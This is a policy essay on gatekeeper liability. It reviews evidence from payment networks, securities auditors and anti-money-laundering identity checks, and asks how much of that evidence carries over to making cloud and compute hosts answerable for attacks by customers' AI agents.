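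The best-known US dispute over harm to honest customers concerns Operation Choke Point, an investigation the Justice Department began in 2013 to stop banks and payment processors from helping fraudulent merchants take money from people's accounts. Payday lenders and gun dealers said that banks were closing their accounts out of fear of the authorities. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, had published a list of high-risk merchants that included ammunition and tobacco sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. It withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017. How many lawful businesses lost accounts because of the operation remains in dispute, since a bank can close an account for many reasons and rarely has to give one.

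Payment companies have also cut off customers who had no legal finding against them. In August 2010 the Pentagon publicly threatened WikiLeaks over leaked military documents, and within a week the payment processor Moneybookers closed the site's account. PayPal did the same in December.

In July 2025 a campaign by Collective Shout, an Australian group, had a similar effect on video games. The group asked payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for PC games, removed a number of adult games and banned content that breaks the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Itch.io, a marketplace for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Many of these games were legal, and many contained nothing the campaign had complained about.

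Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Visa said it makes no moral judgments about legal purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, said Mastercard had refused to deal with it directly, and that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. Each company could say that another had made the decision, and a developer whose game had been removed had nobody obvious to appeal to. A chain of cloud hosts, inference hosts and resellers could easily produce the same result.

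On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an order against "debanking", the refusal of banking services to people because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The order directs federal bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that have refused customers on such grounds. American banks can now get into trouble for wrongly refusing customers as well as for wrongly serving them. That may be a healthy correction, but it gives banks a reason to wait for clear evidence before they act against a suspected fraudster, who can use the extra time.

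### How far the payment record applies to compute

Payments meet Kraakman's first condition fairly well. Sellers of counterfeit goods and push payment scammers are hard to identify or prosecute, and victims' banks recover little of the stolen money (16 per cent of the value of eligible British claims).

The second condition, weak private incentives, holds best where the victim is someone outside the transaction. Acquiring banks had a reason to drop sellers who cheated buyers, because the banks had to cover the refunds. But people who bought cheap counterfeit software usually got software that worked, so they had no complaint. The loss fell on the company that made the original, much as a theatre would bear the loss from an attack launched from a host's server.

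Card networks and banks have not been consistently reliable enforcers. Complaints against the software sellers worked because they were persistent and covered the whole trade. Less complete campaigns mostly led sellers to switch banks, and the British rule may have moved some fraud abroad.

Counterfeits, at least, were unusually cheap to detect. A shop has to be open to the public, so a brand owner could get proof by buying the product for a few tens of dollars. An AI agent preparing to attack a theatre sells nothing, so the theatre can't check for it with a similar purchase. The host would have to detect the attack itself or wait for the theatre to notice it.

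Compute also has no equivalent of Visa. Thousands of banks follow the card networks' rules because they would lose much of their business if a network expelled them. No comparable body can expel a cloud host, so a host that tolerates abuse can go on renting out servers. The nearest equivalent may be the few developers that control access to the strongest closed models and can set conditions for resellers. But an operator willing to settle for an open-weight model can avoid those developers.

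Payments are also easier to reverse. A buyer can dispute a card payment months later, and a bank can hold a suspicious transfer for a few hours with little harm if it is legitimate. A host can switch off a server, but it cannot recover data that an agent has already copied, and switching off an innocent customer's server may take down their business. Requiring a deposit, as acquiring banks do, would not help much either, because a seller's whole revenue passes through its bank, whereas a host receives only the rent. If an operator pays $50 a month, a deposit of a tenth of six months' payments would be $30.

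Counterfeit sellers could not easily replace card payments with cryptocurrency, because they needed ordinary shoppers to use it. Some software sellers that lost their card accounts tried Bitcoin, apparently without success. An operator renting a server for an AI agent needs only one host that accepts cryptocurrency, and some hosts already accept stablecoin payments made by software. Card networks could still threaten the merchant account of a careless host that takes cards from other customers, but they would have no leverage over one that takes only cryptocurrency.

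## Auditors, underwriters and lawyers in securities fraud

An auditor's main job, unlike a bank's or a card network's, is to check its client for the benefit of people outside the company. A company with shares on a US exchange must publish accounts that an independent auditor has examined. When it sells new shares, it normally also hires an underwriter, an investment bank that buys the shares and resells them to the public, and lawyers who help write the prospectus. Someone buying $1,000 of shares cannot count the inventory in the company's warehouses or read its contracts, so they depend on professionals who can. Judges depend on such professionals too. Eckstein and Shapira note in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that US courts count a board's reliance on outside experts as evidence that the directors did their duty.

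Many scholars long thought that concern for reputation would keep auditors, underwriters and lawyers honest with little help from the law, because one client's fees are rarely worth a damaged reputation. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes reputation as the main theme of the scholarship since the 1980s. Some writers saw no need for investors to have any right to sue auditors.

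### How Enron damaged the reputation theory

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, but its worldwide revenue was more than $8 billion, so in theory it had no reason to risk its reputation for one client.

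In *Understanding Enron* (2002), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, offered two explanations for why auditors approved doubtful accounts. The first is that doing so had become more profitable and less risky. Court rulings and statutes in the 1990s had made it harder for investors to sue auditors, while audit firms were selling more consulting to the companies they audited. About half of the $52 million Enron paid its auditor was for work other than the audit. A company that sacks its auditor has to announce it, which may alarm investors, but it can quietly punish an uncooperative auditor by cancelling the consulting. The second explanation is that during the share boom of the late 1990s, investors cared less about who had checked the accounts, so a good reputation was worth less to auditors. He thought the problem went well beyond Enron. US companies corrected their published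 earnings about 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997, and 156 times in 2000.

An audit firm's interests can also differ from those of its partners. Enron brought in less than 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue, but it was the main client of the partner in charge of its audit. In 2001 Enron complained about an accounting specialist at Andersen who had objected to its methods, and Andersen took him off Enron's work. Partnoy argues that even a firm acting purely in its own interest may let its reputation decline, because it can sometimes gain more by exploiting its reputation than by preserving it.

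In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Only four audit firms of that size remained, which gave regulators a reason to avoid destroying another. Regulators would have the same reason to avoid shutting down one of the largest cloud hosts.

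### Lawsuits, inspections and helpers whom investors cannot sue

Underwriters face the toughest lawsuits. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue an underwriter if the registration statement, the document a company files before selling new securities, contains an important falsehood, even if they can't show that the underwriter knew about it. The underwriter can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement, which is called the due-diligence defence. It may rely on audited figures unless it had reason to think they were wrong. After the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2002, the banks that had sold its bonds argued that they had relied on the auditor. A federal judge ruled in 2004 that a jury could find they had ignored warning signs, and the banks settled for about $6 billion.

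The defence puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. A similar rule would considerably help a theatre suing a cloud host, because the theatre would not know what the host had checked. But an underwriter may spend weeks investigating one sale for a fee of millions of dollars, and a court could hardly expect a host to put the same effort into investigating a customer who pays $50 a month.

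Auditors can face Section 11 claims too, and since Enron they have had to undergo inspections. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to replace a system in which audit firms reviewed one another. Its inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They read parts of selected audits and publish a report on whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They can fault a firm even if no investor has lost anything. The Act also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to audit clients, and gave the job of hiring the auditor to independent directors instead of managers.

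The Supreme Court has protected people who help with a fraud but make no statement to investors. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), a bank acting for bondholders had doubts about the value of the land securing a bond issue, but delayed an independent review until after the bonds were sold. The Court ruled 5–4 that private investors cannot sue someone only for aiding a securities fraud. *Stoneridge* (2008) concerned two suppliers that helped a cable company, Charter Communications, inflate its revenue. Charter overpaid them by $20 for each cable box, and they returned the money by buying advertising from Charter. The Court held that investors could not sue the suppliers because the investors had not relied on anything the suppliers did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, can still pursue such helpers, but it cannot pursue every case.

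These limits can save the people they protect a great deal of money. Three of Enron's banks settled with shareholders in 2005 for a total of more than $6 billion. Others kept fighting, and an appeals court blocked the claims against them in 2007. The Supreme Court refused to revive those claims a week after *Stoneridge*. Securities lawyers also benefit, because the documents they draft usually go out in the client's name. Rules that followed Sarbanes-Oxley require them to report evidence of serious violations to senior people inside the company, but not to the authorities.

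A compute host looks rather like the suppliers in *Stoneridge* because it tells an agent's victims nothing. But the Court was interpreting securities law, so its rulings do not decide what a host owes under ordinary tort law.

### Did inspection change what auditors did?

Some foreign governments refused to let US inspectors visit their auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared these auditors with ones open to inspection, looking at their work for foreign companies registered with the SEC. Auditors open to inspection more often issued going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups of auditors did not observably differ before inspections began, which makes it less likely that national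 differences explain the result.

One of Lamoreaux's measures of audit quality, the going-concern opinion, is doubtful. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* used data from individual inspections and found that audits with a going-concern opinion were more likely to have deficiencies, perhaps because auditors treat the warning as a disclaimer. Lamoreaux's results on financial controls and earnings don't depend on that measure.

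Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how far share prices moved for a given surprise in a company's earnings, on the theory that investors react more strongly to figures they believe. After inspections began, the reaction grew by almost 20 per cent relative to foreign companies on US exchanges whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. News that once moved a share price by 5 per cent would now move it by nearly 6. The reaction also grew among clients of small US auditors, whose first inspections were spread over three years, which makes other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley a less likely cause. The study shows that investors trusted the accounts more, but it does not directly show that the accounts were better. Two of its three authors had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB.

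DeFond and Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors who had received critical inspections issued more adverse opinions on clients' financial controls in fiscal years 2010 to 2013. This is evidence against the common criticism that inspections merely produce more paperwork, since better filing alone would not have led to more adverse opinions. These auditors also charged higher fees, so clients paid for at least part of the improvement.

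Inspection also seems to affect clients outside the regulator's reach. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality?* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examined companies from 55 countries that had no US listing but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. Their audits improved after the auditor's first inspection. Clients can also benefit when their auditor does well in an inspection. According to *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, companies whose auditor received a report free of deficiencies raised extra outside capital worth 1.4 per cent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 per cent of assets. Honest customers of a compute host that did well in its inspection might benefit similarly if websites became more willing to accept its traffic.

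The United States eventually got inspectors into China and Hong Kong by threatening to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* attributes the breakthrough, in December 2022, to the law that made this threat. Liu and Wu (2025), in *Foregone Growth and Missing IPO*, estimate that the threat reduced growth in the inputs those companies used by 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong. A government could similarly threaten to deny foreign hosts access to its customers and suppliers if they refuse inspection, but only hosts that want that access would have much reason to comply.

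### BF Borgers and the limits of inspection

BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, grew after inspectors found serious problems in its work. The PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) lists eight of the nine audits inspected in 2019, and all ten inspected in 2021, as lacking enough evidence for the firm's opinion. Inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so these figures may exaggerate how bad the rest were. Between the two inspections, the firm's listed clients rose from 80 to 168, while the number of partners responsible for them rose only from three to four.

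In May 2024, the SEC (2024) found that the firm's staff had copied old audit files, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. More than 1,500 filings by 369 clients included the firm's work between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least three-quarters of those filings relied on work that broke the PCAOB's standards. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from auditing companies that report to the SEC.

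The published inspection results had not stopped clients from hiring the firm, and might even have attracted companies with something to hide. The first version of the 2021 report also left out criticisms of the firm's quality control, because the law keeps these confidential for 12 months to give a firm time to fix the problems. Research summarised by the American Accounting Association found that companies that shop for a lenient auditor receive fewer going-concern opinions and publish more misstatements, and that Sarbanes-Oxley has done little to change this. A compute host with bad inspection results could likewise attract operators its competitors had turned away. An inspector therefore needs the power to stop a failing host from taking new customers, and has to look at what the host did as well as its records.

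### Falling deficiency rates and a weaker regulator

In 2025 inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8 per cent of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2023. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's trade body, presents the overall fall as meaningful progress. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he reports that an overall fall as large as the one from 2024 to 2025 had a one in 14,000 chance of happening at random, according to a calculation that Anthropic's AI model Claude made and he checked.

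Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC under President Trump has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and Kramer thinks some did so successfully because the dates on the four reports are spread over nine weeks, though he admits this is speculation. Inspectors have not been lenient with every firm. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they faulted 66 per cent of the audits of brokerage firms they selected in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent in 2024. This is consistent with either real improvement at the largest firms or leniency towards them alone.

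Enforcement has declined too. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and that penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has since proposed dropping a requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control. Investors can bring Section 11 claims regardless of the regulator's budget, which is a good reason not to rely on inspection alone. Inspection and litigation can also reinforce each other. The University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research showing that published inspection findings increase audit firms' exposure to lawsuits.

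### Strict liability, rewards and a duty to report

Partnoy proposed in 2001, before Enron's collapse, that auditors should pay for false accounts regardless of fault, up to a limit. Coffee made a similar proposal after the collapse. Coffee would cap the payment at a multiple, perhaps ten times, of the highest annual revenue the auditor had recently received from the client. Partnoy would make the auditor pay a percentage of the company's own liability. The law would set a minimum percentage, and an auditor could publicly accept a higher one to show its confidence in the accounts. Partnoy objects that Coffee's cap is unrelated to the size of the fraud. Ten times an average audit fee of $1.3 million is $13 million, which was close to an ordinary settlement at the time. But the settlement over fraud at Cendant was $3.5 billion, and an auditor liable for 5 per cent of that would pay $175 million.

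Coffee's cap would suit compute hosts even less. A customer who pays $50 a month brings in $600 a year, so the host would owe at most ten times that, $6,000. Partnoy's method would produce a similar figure for the theatre's $100,000 loss, since 5 per cent of it is $5,000. For a disaster costing $1 billion, the host would still owe at most $6,000 under Coffee's cap but $50 million under Partnoy's percentage. However, Partnoy's percentage applies to what the main wrongdoer pays in a settlement or judgment. If nobody can find the operator, there is no such payment, and a court would have to assess the harm itself.

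Assaf Hamdani, who had warned that internet providers would exclude honest subscribers if held liable, called for wider gatekeeper liability after Enron. The two positions are compatible because an auditor learns a lot about each client and can charge a risky one more, while an internet provider knows very little about a subscriber. A cloud host is probably closer to an internet provider than to an auditor.

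Cunningham argues for rewards partly from psychological evidence that they can change behaviour more effectively than threats. He cites Hamdani and Kraakman's proposal to reward outside directors who prove, after a scandal, that they had not been careless. A government could pay hosts for each attack they stopped, but it would have to confirm the attacks carefully, because hosts paid for suspicions alone would report too many customers. Even then, a host might accept suspicious customers in order to be paid for catching them.

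Gadinis and Mangels propose a duty for gatekeepers to report suspicions to a regulator, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. A gatekeeper would not have to do anything more to stop the client, and if it acted in good faith, it would be immune from claims arising from its report. Tuch thinks this could make gatekeepers report earlier, before they become too close to a client, and make it harder for them to pretend not to notice.

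His main concern is how courts would interpret the immunity. If they read it narrowly, an underwriter that reports a suspicion has shown that it knew of warning signs, and may have to investigate more thoroughly than if it had said nothing. If they read it broadly, the underwriter can send a report and stop investigating. Suppose a host reports the ticket agent on Monday but leaves it running, and the agent attacks the theatre on Thursday. The report could become the theatre's best evidence against the host under the narrow reading, while the broad reading could prevent the theatre from recovering anything from the host. A possible compromise is to make the report inadmissible as evidence but keep the host liable if it failed to suspend an agent that it could see was attacking someone.

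### How the securities case scores on Kraakman's conditions

| Condition | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties do not deter the main wrongdoers | Partly met | Executives have names and can go to prison, but a bankrupt company cannot repay losses on Enron's scale |
| Private incentives are too weak | Met | Reputation did not stop Andersen, and companies can shop for a lenient auditor |
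| Gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct | Partly met | A listed company needs an auditor, but BF Borgers was available |
| Rules can bring about detection at reasonable cost | Mostly met | Auditors already examine the accounts, and inspection improved their work, though fees rose |

The case for holding compute hosts liable is stronger than the case for auditors on the first condition, because some operators are anonymous and have no assets within reach. It is weaker on the third, because a company needs an auditor's signature to sell shares on a US exchange, while an agent can connect to a website without a certificate from its host. Misconduct is also likely to be harder for hosts to detect than for auditors.

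### Would a host have the same conflict of interest?

A host, like an auditor, earns its income from the people it would have to police. Nathan Lundstrom, a former auditor quoted by the University of Kansas, calls this an "odd business model" because auditors have to please the clients whose mistakes they are looking for. The conflict is probably mild for most of a host's customers, because a host would hardly miss an operator who pays $50 a month, and handling one complaint could cost more than that. The greater danger with such customers is that the host won't find them worth investigating.

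The conflict is much stronger with the largest customers. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure cloud services from Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Much of the agents' activity on the German programming wiki in 2026 came from Azure addresses. A Microsoft employee who wanted to cut off such a customer over a wiki moderator's complaint would be in a harder position than the Andersen specialist who objected to Enron's accounting. Small hosts can have a similar conflict if most of their income comes from a class of customers who want to avoid questions.

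In one respect, hosts have less reason to be strict, or even to appear strict, than the outside compliance advisers Eckstein and Shapira describe. Those advisers want prosecutors and investors to think them diligent, but want the managers who hire them to think them lenient. The managers also benefit from the advisers' reputation for diligence, because it earns the company credit with the authorities. An operator who rents a server gets little from the host's reputation for strictness.

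Some of the remedies used for auditors would be hard to apply to hosts. Independent directors can hire a company's auditor, but an operator deals with its host directly. A host could still keep the staff who handle abuse complaints separate from those who sell to large customers, and a government could send inspectors whom the host does not choose or pay. The inspectors should publish their results under the host's name. *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality* finds that share prices react to audit inspections only when investors can link the result to a particular company. Inspectors could examine every complaint about a host's largest customers, which the host would be most tempted to ignore, and a random sample of the rest.

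## Identity checks by company-formation agents and banks

Unlike auditors, whose clients' names are public, company-formation agents and banks have to find out who their clients are. A formation agent registers companies for customers, often online and for as little as a few hundred dollars. Many of these are shell companies, which have no business of their own but can hold a bank account, own property or rent a server. Most shell companies have lawful uses, but if nobody recorded who controls one, investigators can trace a crime to the company but no further. International rules have long called for formation agents and banks to check identities, so there is good evidence on what such a duty achieves.

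### What the rules require

A bank that takes on a company as a customer must collect identity documents and find the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls the company. It must then watch the account for payments that don't fit the company's business, and report suspicions to a government agency without telling the customer. In the United States, this system began with a 1970 law that required banks to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress expanded banks' duties to check customers after the attacks of September 2001 (Judge and Kashyap, *Anti-Money Laundering*, 2024).

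The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for identity checks, which more than 180 countries have accepted. Under this standard, firms should examine risky customers more closely than safe ones. But it binds company-formation agents only if national law imposes it, and many countries, including the United States, did not license or regulate these agents when researchers first tested them on a large scale.

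### Asking 3,773 agents for an anonymous company

For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries. Each email asked for confidentiality and asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed.

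The researchers assigned versions of the email at random. In the low-risk version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government purchasing, a field known for bribery. In the terrorism version, the customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the international rule, threatened penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

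The table gives the main results outside the separate US sample, as percentages of the emails sent.

| Version of the email | Offered a company with no identity check | Asked for uncertified documents | Asked for certified documents | Refused | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
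| Mentions the rule | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Mentions the rule and penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Offers extra money | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

Across both samples, 48 per cent of replies did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of an official photo document, and 22 per cent asked for no documents at all. The second figure is more worrying, because even an uncertified passport scan gives the police a lead. One agent offered to register a company anonymously for an extra $25.

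Company-formation agents did not examine the corruption-risk customer more closely than the low-risk one. In both cases, about a third of those that replied asked for certified documents. Fewer agents replied to the corruption-risk customer, which could be a quiet way of refusing. The researchers doubt that silence usually meant caution, because about nine in ten of the silent agents also ignored a harmless follow-up asking whether they were still in business. But the researchers assigned the emails at random, so the extra 13 percentage points of silence in response to the terrorism version probably do reflect caution.

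The evidence that agents can be bribed is weaker than the report suggests. When offered extra money, agents asked for certified documents less often, but they also offered a company with no check less often, a drop that could be due to chance. Threats had a clearer effect when they named an enforcer the agent knew. In the US sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service cut the share of emails that produced an offer with no check from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. Elsewhere, mentioning penalties from the FATF made no significant difference.

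### Tax havens did better than rich countries

Findley and colleagues calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered to form a company without an identity check. The count was about 8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. In the United States, ten of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents, and 41.5 per cent of replies included no request for documents of any kind.

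These were only offers, and an agent might have asked for documents before completing a sale, but a small test with real purchases had a similar result. According to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, a journalist bought one company in Belize and another in Delaware in 2012. Only the Belize firm checked the buyer's identity.

The American results mostly show how company-formation agents behave when no regulator makes them check identities. Findley and colleagues report near-perfect records in several countries that do regulate these agents, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a similar duty on compute hosts. Cost does not seem to be the obstacle, since poorer countries did better than rich ones. Some of the perfect records may be partly luck, because the ranking includes countries where the researchers sent as few as 25 emails. If one agent in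 ten in such a country would skip the check, 25 emails would still have about a 7 per cent chance of not finding one.

Strict laws are not enough on their own, however. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the results with a score for each jurisdiction's laws in 2010. Stricter laws were associated with better behaviour, but they accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation between jurisdictions. British agents did somewhat worse than British law would predict.

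The same paper describes how the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of tighter rules. The share of emails that produced an offer with no check had risen slightly, from 8.7 to 10 per cent, and requests for certified documents had fallen from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The researchers had searched for agents more thoroughly the second time, so the two groups are not strictly comparable, but there was no sign of improvement. The main reform of the decade was the creation of public registers of company owners. These relied on owners to declare themselves and did not verify the entries, which included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", on the British register.

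### Do banks check more carefully?

A bank has far more to lose than a small formation agent, because regulators inspect it and some have fined banks billions of dollars. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real shell companies and asked for accounts at all the world's internationally connected banks, sending more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks. The companies came from places with different levels of risk, from Australia and New Zealand to Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. Their stated revenue ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, and some emails insisted that the owner's identity stay secret.

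Banks answered 22.7 per cent of the emails, according to an earlier draft of the study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021). They showed no more interest in the $30 million company than in the $500,000 one, and most differences in risk changed their answers little or not at all. The abstract of the published study is slightly more favourable, describing banks as "moderately responsive to risk", though with small effects. The researchers think bank employees follow standard routines, such as using the same checklist for every company account, and don't assess each customer individually.

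The exceptions were emails that demanded secrecy or came from the Pakistani entity. Banks refused these more often, but they did not ask more often for the owner's identity. They seem to have responded to risk by turning customers away rather than checking them more closely.

An email exchange is only the first step in opening an account, and a bank may check more thoroughly later. But other evidence also suggests that banks don't check customers properly. A 2011 review by the British regulator, which the draft cites, found that more than half of the banks it examined had failed to make the extra checks required for high-risk customers. Some explained that the customer was "very nice" or came from a respectable family. In 2019 David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, said that banks' preventive measures had a "100% failure rate" and had often become a "tick-box process".

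### What the system catches and what it costs

Ronald Pol estimates that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances (*Anti-money laundering*, 2020). He estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of some $3 trillion a year, and that the rules cost banks and other businesses more than $300 billion (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*, 2021). Judge and Kashyap cite higher estimates of the share caught, 0.2 per cent from the United Nations and 1.1 per cent from Europol, the EU's police agency. All of these percentages depend on a guess at how much criminal money exists.

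The cost figures are rough too. Judge and Kashyap cite an industry survey that put worldwide spending on financial-crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022. Oliver Bullough's 2026 book on money laundering gives a figure of $200 billion a year, according to ACAMS's *Figuring Out Why Money Laundering Wins*. Nobody has separated out what banks would have spent anyway to protect themselves from fraud.

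US firms filed just over 60,000 suspicion reports in 1996, 1.7 million in 2014 and 3.6 million in 2022. More businesses now have to file, and software may be detecting more crime. But a bank can be fined heavily for failing to report a criminal and loses little by filing an unnecessary report, so some of the increase probably comes from banks protecting themselves. Proposals to extend the same reporting duty to other gatekeepers, such as the one by Gadinis and Mangels, could have the same effect. A host could avoid punishment by reporting every odd customer, but those reports would be of little use to the police.

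### What seizures leave out

Judge and Kashyap criticise the system but argue that the amount seized is a poor measure of its success, because if the rules deterred every launderer, there would be nothing to seize. They conclude that the rules are much better than none, partly because investigators use the reports. A US government survey of staff at six law-enforcement agencies found that 72 per cent had used the reports in existing investigations between 2015 and 2018. At the Internal Revenue Service, more than 83 per cent of the criminal investigations recommended for prosecution over three years had a main suspect who appeared in a related report, though the report did not necessarily help the case.

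Deterrence could matter far more than seizures. In the model of Ferwerda (2008), in *The Economics of Crime and Money Laundering*, a higher chance of being caught laundering money makes the underlying crime less attractive. On Pol's figures, if each dollar of criminal income counts as a dollar of harm, the rules would roughly cover their cost by preventing a tenth of that income, even if they never seized anything. But how much they prevent is unknown, and Pol complains that after 30 years the system still has no measure of whether it reduces crime. Officials also disagree about its purpose. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, heard answers across the EU that ranged from fighting drug crime to complying with the FATF's recommendations.

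Defenders of the rules are right that low seizures do not prove failure, but they have no direct evidence of success either. The experiments are more informative because they test only whether formation agents will set up anonymous companies. They show that a patient criminal could probably still find one who would, so any deterrence from the rules has to come from the delay, expense and risk of the search.

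### Lawful customers whom banks avoid

Banks sometimes respond to the rules by dropping a whole category of customer, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which carried a large share of the money Somalis abroad sent to their families. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure.

Hamdani's warning about internet providers also applies to banks. A small money-transfer firm might bring a bank a few thousand dollars a year but expose it to a fine in the millions if one of the firm's users finances terrorism. Judge and Kashyap see an unavoidable conflict among effective controls, civil liberties and access to banking, but they think the present system could improve a good deal before gains in one required losses in another.

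For compute hosts, the equivalent would be to refuse everyone from certain countries, or everyone who runs an AI agent. Either policy would be cheap and would not require the host to learn anything about individual customers.

### The United States gives up its register of owners

Congress tried to close the gap that the Delaware agents had exposed. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required most companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. Reporting began in January 2024, and the rule applied to tens of millions of companies. In March 2025, after months of conflicting court orders, the Treasury said it would not enforce the requirement against US companies, and an interim rule exempted them later that month.

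The final rule making the exemption permanent took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and only about owners who are not Americans. A foreign criminal who forms a company in Delaware therefore does not have to report who owns it. FinCEN also plans to delete what Americans have already filed.

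The courts did not force this retreat. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, and a request for Supreme Court review was still pending in August. *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reason was the burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. A duty to identify cloud customers would invite the same objection, because almost everyone who had to comply would be honest.

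US banks must still identify a company's owners when it first opens an account, though since February 2026 they have had to repeat the check for later accounts only if they have a reason to. But an operator could avoid the check by forming a US company, never opening a bank account for it and paying for servers in stablecoins. If that company's AI agent attacked the theatre, investigators might find no federal record of the owner.

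### The identity rules and Kraakman's conditions

The case fits Kraakman's first two conditions well. Ordinary penalties do not deter people who cannot be identified. Formation agents also have little reason of their own to check who their customers are, because the victims of shell-company fraud are not their customers and some customers will pay more for anonymity.

The case is weakest on the third condition, reliable prevention. Identity checks have worked in a few well-supervised places, but a refused customer can go elsewhere. The fourth condition is only partly met. Asking for a passport is cheap, and an outsider can easily verify that a firm does it. But trying to work out whether a customer with a valid passport is involved in wrongdoing is expensive, and presumably accounts for most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent.

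### What this predicts for small cloud resellers

Hundreds of small firms buy computing power from large cloud hosts and resell it. If a law required 300 of them to check identities, and they behaved like the formation agents in the 2020–21 experiment, about 30 would still rent a server to someone who showed no documents. At the rate found in tax havens, 12 would. An operator would then have to approach about 25 firms to find one, which may discourage a person, but an AI agent could write to all 300 in an afternoon. The rule would stop a determined operator only if almost every firm complied, though it would still catch careless ones.

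Supervision also tends to fail at small firms. After US regulators tightened control of banks, some dirty money moved to money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses. Congress gave these businesses similar duties in 1994, but Judge and Kashyap report that the Internal Revenue Service has supervised them far less effectively than bank regulators supervise banks. A regulator that concentrated on the largest cloud hosts would probably cause a similar shift to smaller ones.

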